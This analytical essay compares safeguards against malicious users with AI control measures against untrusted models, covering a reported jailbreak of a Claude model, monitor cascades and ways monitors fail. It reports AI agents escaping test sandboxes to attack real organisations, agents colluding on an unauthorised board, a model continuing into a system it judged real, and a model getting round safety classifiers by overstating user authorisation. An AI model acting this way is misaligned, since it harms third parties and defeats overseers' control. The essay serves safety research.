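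The government later gave only a general explanation. Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the Commerce Department's export controls. According to S&P Global (2026), he told a congressional committee in July that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said assessments were the job of the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Other agencies had not reviewed the order, and Kessler said they did not have to.

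Unnamed officials claimed in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened the full cyber abilities of the stronger model, and that Anthropic had dismissed the government's concerns. People close to Anthropic denied this and said officials had demanded the model's removal within 90 minutes without giving details. On the jailbreak, Cybersecurity Dive notes that a coalition of leading security experts shared Anthropic's view that weaker models had the same problem.

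On the published evidence, Anthropic has the better argument about the jailbreak itself. A safety case concerns the harm a model adds, and a model adds very little harm by giving help that people can already get from weaker models. But Anthropic had asked the government to rely on test results that outsiders could not examine in detail. An official who learned that a major partner had got past the safeguards within days of release had some reason to doubt those results.

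The restrictions ended in two stages. On 26 June, Lutnick let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* quotes him as writing that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for these trusted partners. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that his department had evaluated "diversion risks" and that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases. In export control, diversion means that goods reach someone other than the approved user.

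On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. His statement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, refers to the diversion risks "now presented" by the models. By then Anthropic had trained its new classifier against the method in Amazon's report. But Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced models*, notes that neither side specified which changes to Fable 5 had led the government to lift the ban.

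The order of events suggests that the government cared at least as much about who had access as about how strong the classifiers were. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, came back first because the government could approve its users one by one. According to Anthropic, the government's own testers at CAISI had tested Fable 5's safeguards from before and after the change and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

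The legal tool also had little to do with the quality of safeguards. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for a particular export. Commerce cited a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but applied the restriction to all foreign nationals. It is unclear whether sending someone a model's answer counts as exporting the model. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the order on that point.

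Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, called the episode an example of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking", according to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a legal process with clear rules and technical grounds. It has promised designated government partners early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, so the partners can run their own tests before release.

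An executive order from earlier in June already provided for voluntary government vetting for up to 30 days before release, though Newsday reported at the end of the month that officials had not fully developed the process. Ten full-time testers could put in about 1,700 hours in 30 days, roughly as many as participants spent on the bounty for Anthropic's production classifiers. Finding no universal jailbreak in that time would leave the same doubts as it did in the bounty. A government that wants more certainty will have to keep testing after release, or decide in advance how serious a jailbreak must be before it withdraws a model.

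## Which AI control techniques carry over when the user is untrusted

Safety cases for misuse treat the user as dangerous, while AI control researchers treat the model that way. Some researchers have worked on both problems. In January 2024, Ryan Greenblatt, the first author of the 2023 paper *AI Control*, wrote a plan against misuse for Redwood Research, *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, with contributions from Buck Shlegeris. Greenblatt and Shlegeris expect attackers to keep finding jailbreaks for any single model. But someone who wants to build a biological weapon would probably need hundreds or thousands of answers, and the developer has to catch only one of those requests to ban the person and alert the FBI. Several control techniques can help the developer catch one.

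### Testing against a worst-case opponent

Control evaluations carry over well to untrusted users because they were developed from misuse testing. In these evaluations, a red team tries to cause harm on the untrusted model's behalf.

Greenblatt's test differs from Anthropic's bounties in what counts as a pass. The bounties measured whether testers could get dangerous answers. Redwood Research would have experts in biology and language models send around 50 varied requests for help with bioterrorism, and the safeguards would pass if they almost always caught the team before it finished. If the system has an independent chance q of catching each request, its chance of catching the team is:

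1 − (1 − q)^50

With q at 5%, the system would catch a red team about 92% of the time, so roughly one team in 13 would finish undetected. To catch 99% of teams, it would have to catch nearly 9% of requests. Redwood Research recommends using several red teams, but five would be too few to tell these two systems apart, because the weaker one would still catch all five about two-thirds of the time.

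The developer must also decide how much to tell the testers. Redwood Research would tell them the general countermeasures but not necessarily the private details, and would let them practise on a copy built from open models. According to *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, Anthropic gave government testers much more. They received the design of the safeguards, a list of known weaknesses and live access to the classifiers' scores. A tester who sees the scores can tell whether a failed attempt came close, while an ordinary user learns only whether a request got through. Such a test is harsher than most real attacks, so a good result is more reassuring.

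Developers can construct a worst case more easily for a model than for a user. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's 2025 rules for managing severe risks, suggests that red-teamers could "train an arbitrarily adversarial agent" and check that the monitors catch it. A developer cannot train a person to be as dangerous as possible, so its tests of safeguards against users depend on the attackers it can hire. For example, outside experts broke one of Anthropic's cascades after bounty participants had failed to break it.

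Paid testers have a reason to try their hardest, but a model playing the attacker may not. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic has warned that models may recognise tests more often than researchers believe, and could deliberately do badly on them. A developer testing for misuse can worry less about this when people carry out the attacks, but has the same problem if it uses a model to automate them.

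### Cheap monitors that pass on suspicious cases

A cascade of monitors, like the one Cunningham and colleagues built against misuse, carries over almost unchanged. It saves compute because harm is rare, whether the user or the model causes it.

Redwood Research's plan for cybercrime includes a useful addition. The expensive monitors also check a random sample of requests, including some that the cheap monitor considered harmless. Suppose an attacker has learned to get past the first stage every time, and the second stage checks a random 1% of traffic and recognises 90% of the attacks it sees. The chance of catching at least one of 100 harmful requests is then:

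1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.9)^100 ≈ 60%

This sample would raise average compute from 0.055 to about 0.065, in the units used earlier for Anthropic's cascade. That modest increase would provide some protection if the first stage failed completely. The sample does almost nothing against someone who needs only one answer, because the system would catch that request less than 1% of the time.

Random checks are more effective against a model than against individual users. If one model handles 10 million exchanges a day, a 1% sample gives the developer 100,000 observations of that model, while most users appear in the sample once or not at all. The sample could still miss misbehavior that is extremely rare.

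Activation probes, by contrast, may work better when the untrusted party is the user rather than the model. A user cannot see the model's activations or set them directly, and a model with no harmful aims has no reason to disguise them. A model hiding its intentions might represent them in a form the probe was never trained to recognise. Karne and Kramár and colleagues found that probes also miss many attacks by users, so this advantage is only relative.

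Redwood Research would also vary the monitors. They could use models of different ability, and some could be given only part of the text or a paraphrase of it. This would make it harder for an attacker to write one request that gets past all of them, but each monitor would have less evidence. Anthropic later found that its classifiers were harder to break when they were given more of the exchange at once, so a developer would probably want at least one monitor that reads everything.

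A monitor cannot catch misuse where it is not running, as in the contractor chats that Anthropic ran without its bioweapon filters. AI control has the same gap. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* reports that Anthropic acknowledged, in an October 2026 filing for its planned share offering, that its monitoring for model misbehaviour does not cover every deployment.

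### Rationing human review

Both fields reserve reviewers' time for the cases that monitors rate as most suspicious. This technique carries over well too, and Redwood Research gives an example of how little accuracy it can require. Suppose reviewers can read the most suspicious 0.1% of requests to a biology service. A skilled attacker disguises harmful requests so well that only 5% of them end up in that group. If the attacker needs 100 answers, the chance that reviewers see at least one of the requests is:

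1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 99.4%

This is a surprisingly good result for a monitor that misses 95% of harmful requests, but it depends on how many answers the attacker needs and assumes the misses are independent.

| Assumption | Chance of catching the attacker |
|---|---|
| 100 requests, each with a 5% chance | 99.4% |
| 30 requests instead of 100 | 79% |
| 10 requests instead of 100 | 40% |
| 100 requests, but half of attackers have a disguise that always works and the others face a 10% chance per request | 50% |

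In the last row, the monitor still catches 5% of harmful requests on average, yet half of the attackers escape. A red team that reports only the average catch rate would not reveal this. Redwood Research acknowledges that one to 30 requests might be enough if a model occasionally gives exceptionally good advice, though it doubts that such advice would help a bioterrorist much.

The number of attackers also matters. If 200 people each had a 99.4% chance of being stopped, there would still be about a 70% chance that at least one succeeded. Redwood Research therefore proposes a limit on the whole service. If the FBI had more than three open investigations into attempts to build biological weapons with the developer's models, the developer would have to shut the service down or greatly improve its monitoring, because catching that many attackers would suggest that it had missed others.

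For cybercrime, Redwood Research was willing to accept more misses. It suggested that keeping the damage below $100 million might only require preventing more than 100,000 harmful requests, with people reading the most suspicious 0.01% of traffic. At 10 million requests a day, they would read 1,000. If each took five minutes, the work would take about 83 hours a day, or roughly ten full-time staff. But the estimate assumed that AI would mainly make hackers' labour cheaper. It looks too lenient for models that can find and exploit unknown flaws without a person guiding each step, since one success could do great damage.

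Reading people's conversations also invades their privacy. Redwood Research thought this might prevent human review on a developer's main service, and suggested that users should come to regard requests to powerful models as no more private than emails to a contractor. Banks and law firms have not accepted that view, and under Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards they review flagged conversations themselves. This is a weak safeguard against misuse by the customer, but it suits AI control well, because a bank has no reason to hide a break-in by the model into its own database.

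### Handing risky work to a weaker model

Control researchers give the riskiest work to a weaker model that they trust, and use the stronger one where misbehaviour would do less damage. Fallback applies a similar idea to users. Redwood Research suggested in 2024 that a "dumber model" could answer moderately suspicious requests. Fallback needs no human reviewer, so the developer can use it much more freely than human review. In Redwood Research's example, people read the most suspicious 0.2% of requests, while the system refuses or reroutes the most suspicious 2%.

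The technique needs changes because trust means something different in the two settings. In control, the developer trusts the weaker model not to work against the developer, whereas a fallback model is trusted because it isn't capable enough to help an attacker. An honest model could still explain a dangerous procedure to someone who deceives it, so passing tests for deception is weak evidence that a model is a safe fallback. The developer has to test the model's dangerous knowledge, and test again whenever a newer model takes over, as happened when Anthropic moved Fable 5's biology fallbacks from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5.

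Fallback also gives worse answers to people who didn't choose it. A developer that gives its own sensitive programming work to a weaker model can decide whether the added safety is worth the worse code, but an honest biologist who gets a worse answer because of fallback has no say in the decision.

A visible fallback also gives attackers feedback. But developers can hide from an untrusted model that another model has taken over its task, because they control what it reads and remembers.

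For biology, Redwood Research would go further and have the developer remove most of the subject from the general model's training data. Anyone who needed help with biology would apply for a separate service, prove their identity with a document such as a passport, and pay perhaps five times as much. Anthropic later chose the reverse arrangement for Fable 5, which gives everyone the strong model and takes it away when a classifier flags a request.

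Redwood Research's arrangement would avoid many false positives on the general service, because a model with little knowledge of viruses needs far less safeguarding. But a school pupil with a biology question would get a poor answer, and filtering the data remains costly and imperfect. The arrangement also wouldn't work for cyberattacks. Redwood Research expects any useful general model to be capable of them, so the developer would have to monitor the general service anyway.

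### Having a model monitor itself

If a developer has no trusted model capable enough to judge an untrusted model's work, it can use a second copy of the untrusted model to check the first, with precautions in case the copies collude. Anthropic's self-assessment is similar, since Claude judges its own conversations.

If only users are dangerous, Claude has no motive to hide its own harmful answers when it assesses a conversation. But the user's text is still in the conversation at that point, so one jailbreak could make Claude both give a harmful answer and fail to flag it. Suppose a jailbreak works on 10% of attempts and self-assessment misses 20% of harmful conversations. If the two failures are independent, 2% of attempts succeed unnoticed. If the same wording causes both, 10% do, and self-assessment gives no protection against that jailbreak.

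The published results don't show which case is closer to the truth. The 78% catch rate for self-assessment may include many conversations in which Claude refused to help, which Karne found are easier for monitors to catch. Since an assessment can record a refusal, Anthropic should be able to calculate a separate catch rate for conversations in which Claude complied, which would be a much better test.

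Asking a model a second question, about whether a request is harmful, may help catch misuse. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* reports relatively good results from general models given only a basic prompt to look for misuse. It also reports that leading models lack "metacognitive coherence", meaning that they may answer questions they would classify as harmful if asked. A second question can catch such cases unless the attacker has prepared for it.

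Paraphrasing the conversation before the assessment might break up the wording on which a jailbreak depends, and it could remove signals that one copy of a model had left for another. But self-assessment takes little extra compute because Claude has already processed the conversation, and Claude would have to process a paraphrase from the beginning. Using a different model as the judge would probably separate the two failures better, but that model would also have to read the whole conversation. A developer could limit both checks to high-risk subjects and a random sample of the rest.

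### How a user differs from a model as an opponent

AI control techniques change when they are applied to untrusted users, for two reasons. A developer has much more power over its own model than over its customers, but the model also poses some dangers that no single customer does.

| | Malicious user | Misaligned model |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Many people with unrelated aims | One set of weights running in many conversations |
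| Knowledge of the safeguards | Published documents, visible refusals and tips from other users | Possibly more, from its training data or its work inside the company |
| What the developer can examine | Messages and account details, within the limits of privacy | Activations, reasoning, training and full transcripts |
| Where the harm happens | Usually outside the developer's systems | Often through tools and permissions that the developer controls |
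| What happens after detection | A ban, which the user may appeal or evade | Study, retraining, restriction or withdrawal |

The 99.4% figure in Redwood Research's example assumes that one person sends all 100 requests and loses access after the first catch. If 100 people instead send one request each and share the answers, the developer will probably still catch someone. But it will catch only about five of them on average, and the group will keep the other 95 answers. Redwood Research would make this harder with identity checks and temporary bans on people closely connected to an offender. The *Preparedness Framework* likewise includes preventing banned users from opening new accounts at scale, and suggests measuring how many accounts a red team can create without detection. The framework has no corresponding item for misaligned models.

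OpenAI's safeguards against misaligned models include limiting a model's access to the internet, files and passwords so that it cannot carry out a harmful action. This would make little sense against a user who wants dangerous information, because the answer itself is harmful and the developer cannot take it back once the user has read it. Monitors that check answers after delivery are therefore much less useful against a single severe disclosure than against a model whose actions the developer can still stop or undo.

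After an incident, the developer can study a model in ways it could never study a person. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* describes how Anthropic investigated an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that had attacked a real organisation in January 2026. The model was taking part in a hacking exercise and had accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to leave the exercise eight times, failed, and then found and attacked another machine on the internet.

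Anthropic searched the model's reasoning and found that the model had considered the possibility of an unrelated victim in only 1% of the passages. When Anthropic then questioned it repeatedly, the model described the real machine as a target built for the exercise in 79% of its answers, and as a real machine that was still part of the exercise in the other 21%. These answers agree with the model's reasoning during the attack, which makes an honest mistake more plausible. But the answers and the reasoning came from the same model, so they would be weaker evidence if the developer suspected it of deception.

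By comparison, OpenAI could close the Cambodian scammers' accounts, but it could not examine their private reasoning, put them through the same situation again, or make them less likely to commit fraud. SC Media quotes Anthropic as saying that many of the behaviours in the Opus 4.6 case have changed considerably as its training has developed.

Retraining is difficult because the developer has to check that the model has lost the bad behaviour and hasn't merely learned when to avoid it. According to Kumari, Anthropic also warns that models may understand how people monitor them better than researchers believe. A model may have read about the safeguards or helped to write their code, whereas a user has to discover them from outside.

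A model can also spread harm across many conversations. If it slightly weakened one piece of code in each of thousands of them, no single customer would have much to report. IBTimes UK reports that Anthropic's monitoring may miss such subtle or diffuse misbehaviour. Some methods from misuse detection could help AI control here. The developer could add up flags for each version of a model instead of each account, or use summaries to look for the same odd change across many customers' work.

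Banning a user also requires stronger evidence than withdrawing a model. An innocent user may lose work and access to a useful service, and may be questioned by the police if the case goes further, so the user needs an explanation and a way to appeal. A developer can restrict its own model on weaker evidence without accusing anyone. In practice, it may hesitate longer to withdraw its best model, because that interrupts the service for every customer, while closing one subscription costs it perhaps $20 a month.

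### What to research if only misuse matters

Someone who believes that all serious danger comes from people could still conclude that much of control research is valuable as monitoring engineering. Developers would still need monitors that are cheap to run, good rules for allocating reviewers' time, and tests against determined opponents. In the 2024 plan, Greenblatt similarly expects this style of work on misuse to have "good transfer with the AI control approach". OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also notes that usage monitoring and resistance to jailbreaks can limit what a misaligned model does with its own abilities or another model's.

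The other conclusion is that the distinctive part of control would be unnecessary if models had no harmful aims of their own. Control researchers spend much of their effort on models that might deceive their overseers. They would no longer need to ask whether a model is deliberately failing a test, whether two copies are secretly cooperating, or whether a monitor is reporting honestly. Developers would still have to check models for ordinary mistakes, but they could use simpler methods.

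Control researchers often prefer a weak monitor to a strong one because they can more easily rule out that the weak one is working against them. If the developer distrusted only its users, it could use the strongest monitor it could afford. It would also have reason to move money from research on model deception to identity checks, linked accounts, privacy and appeals, which matter little when the threat is a model.

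A footnote in Greenblatt's plan also supports this second conclusion. In it, he predicts that the solutions to misuse and misalignment will "mostly be separate" in practice. The two statements can both be true, because researchers may learn skills and testing methods from one problem that help with the other, even if a company ends up running different systems for each. Greenblatt considered most research on misuse through a developer's service less valuable, for most people, than research on preventing an AI takeover. Anyone who accepts the misuse-only view would have to reverse that ranking.

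Developers' documents treat misuse and misalignment separately. The *Preparedness Framework* gives three possible arguments that malicious users cannot cause severe harm: the model resists their requests, monitoring stops them in time, or only trustworthy people have access. Its five arguments about misaligned models concern the model's abilities, values, obedience, oversight and permissions. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report also treats misalignment as a separate threat from chemical and biological weapons.

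Separate lists make it easier to notice a missing safeguard, but they don't establish how much of each safeguard is enough. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticises the framework on this point, finding the required level of assurance very unclear for both misuse and misalignment. It considers the directions for misuse fine, but some of those for misalignment "quite worrying".

On balance, the first conclusion is right about the tools and the second about the research agenda. A developer that needs cascades and human reviewers to stop biological misuse can extend them to its own models at fairly little extra cost, so even a small chance of misalignment may justify doing so. Research on secret cooperation between models has few uses against human attackers, so its value depends much more on how likely models are to act against their developers.

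### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents did serious damage without a malicious user. OpenAI was testing their hacking ability in an environment meant to be isolated. The agents found a previously unknown flaw, escaped and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, according to The Insider's *ИИ-модели Claude во время тестов вышли в интернет и взломали три организации*.

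METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, investigated the case in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). It found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to understand how the test would score them.

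Identity checks and account bans would not have helped, because OpenAI itself had set the agents to work. The relevant safeguards were those for untrusted models, such as isolation, limits on communication and monitors that could stop an action in progress. The incident therefore contradicts the strict misuse-only view that models cause harm only when people want them to.

A defender of that view could reply that people had told the agents to hack something and then failed to contain them, so the agents were recklessly pursuing an assigned goal and had no hidden aim of their own. Anthropic's cases fit this explanation fairly well. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic checked over 141,000 test runs and found three incidents in which its models had attacked real organisations. It later found the one with Opus 4.6. A configuration error had left the tests connected to the internet, although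 the models had been told there was no connection. One model stopped when it realised that its target was not part of the exercise.

But the explanation doesn't remove the danger. In another of the incidents, Opus 4.7 recognised that the system it had entered was probably real and continued because it decided that the task must allow it. The Insider reports that two of the three affected organisations had not noticed the intrusions until Anthropic told them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also mentions a case that did not involve an accidental connection. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet after the testers had deliberately given it access.

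These incidents don't show how well safeguard classifiers work on public models, because the Claude models ran without their cyber safeguards, which Anthropic says is standard for such tests. Better evidence comes from Anthropic staff's use of a later model. In its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that internal monitoring caught rare cases of the model working around safety classifiers, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Safeguards built to stop people can therefore also face attempts by the model itself to get around them.

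The evidence for long-term deception is much weaker. According to IBTimes UK, Anthropic found no sign in its four incidents that the models had coordinated with other agents, pursued goals beyond their tasks or tried to evade oversight. The OpenAI agents did coordinate on a large scale, but METR's account of their motive does not require any aim beyond the test. After July 2026, someone can still doubt that models will ever scheme against people, but they have reason to want isolation and action monitoring because agents can do harm while trying to complete an assigned task.
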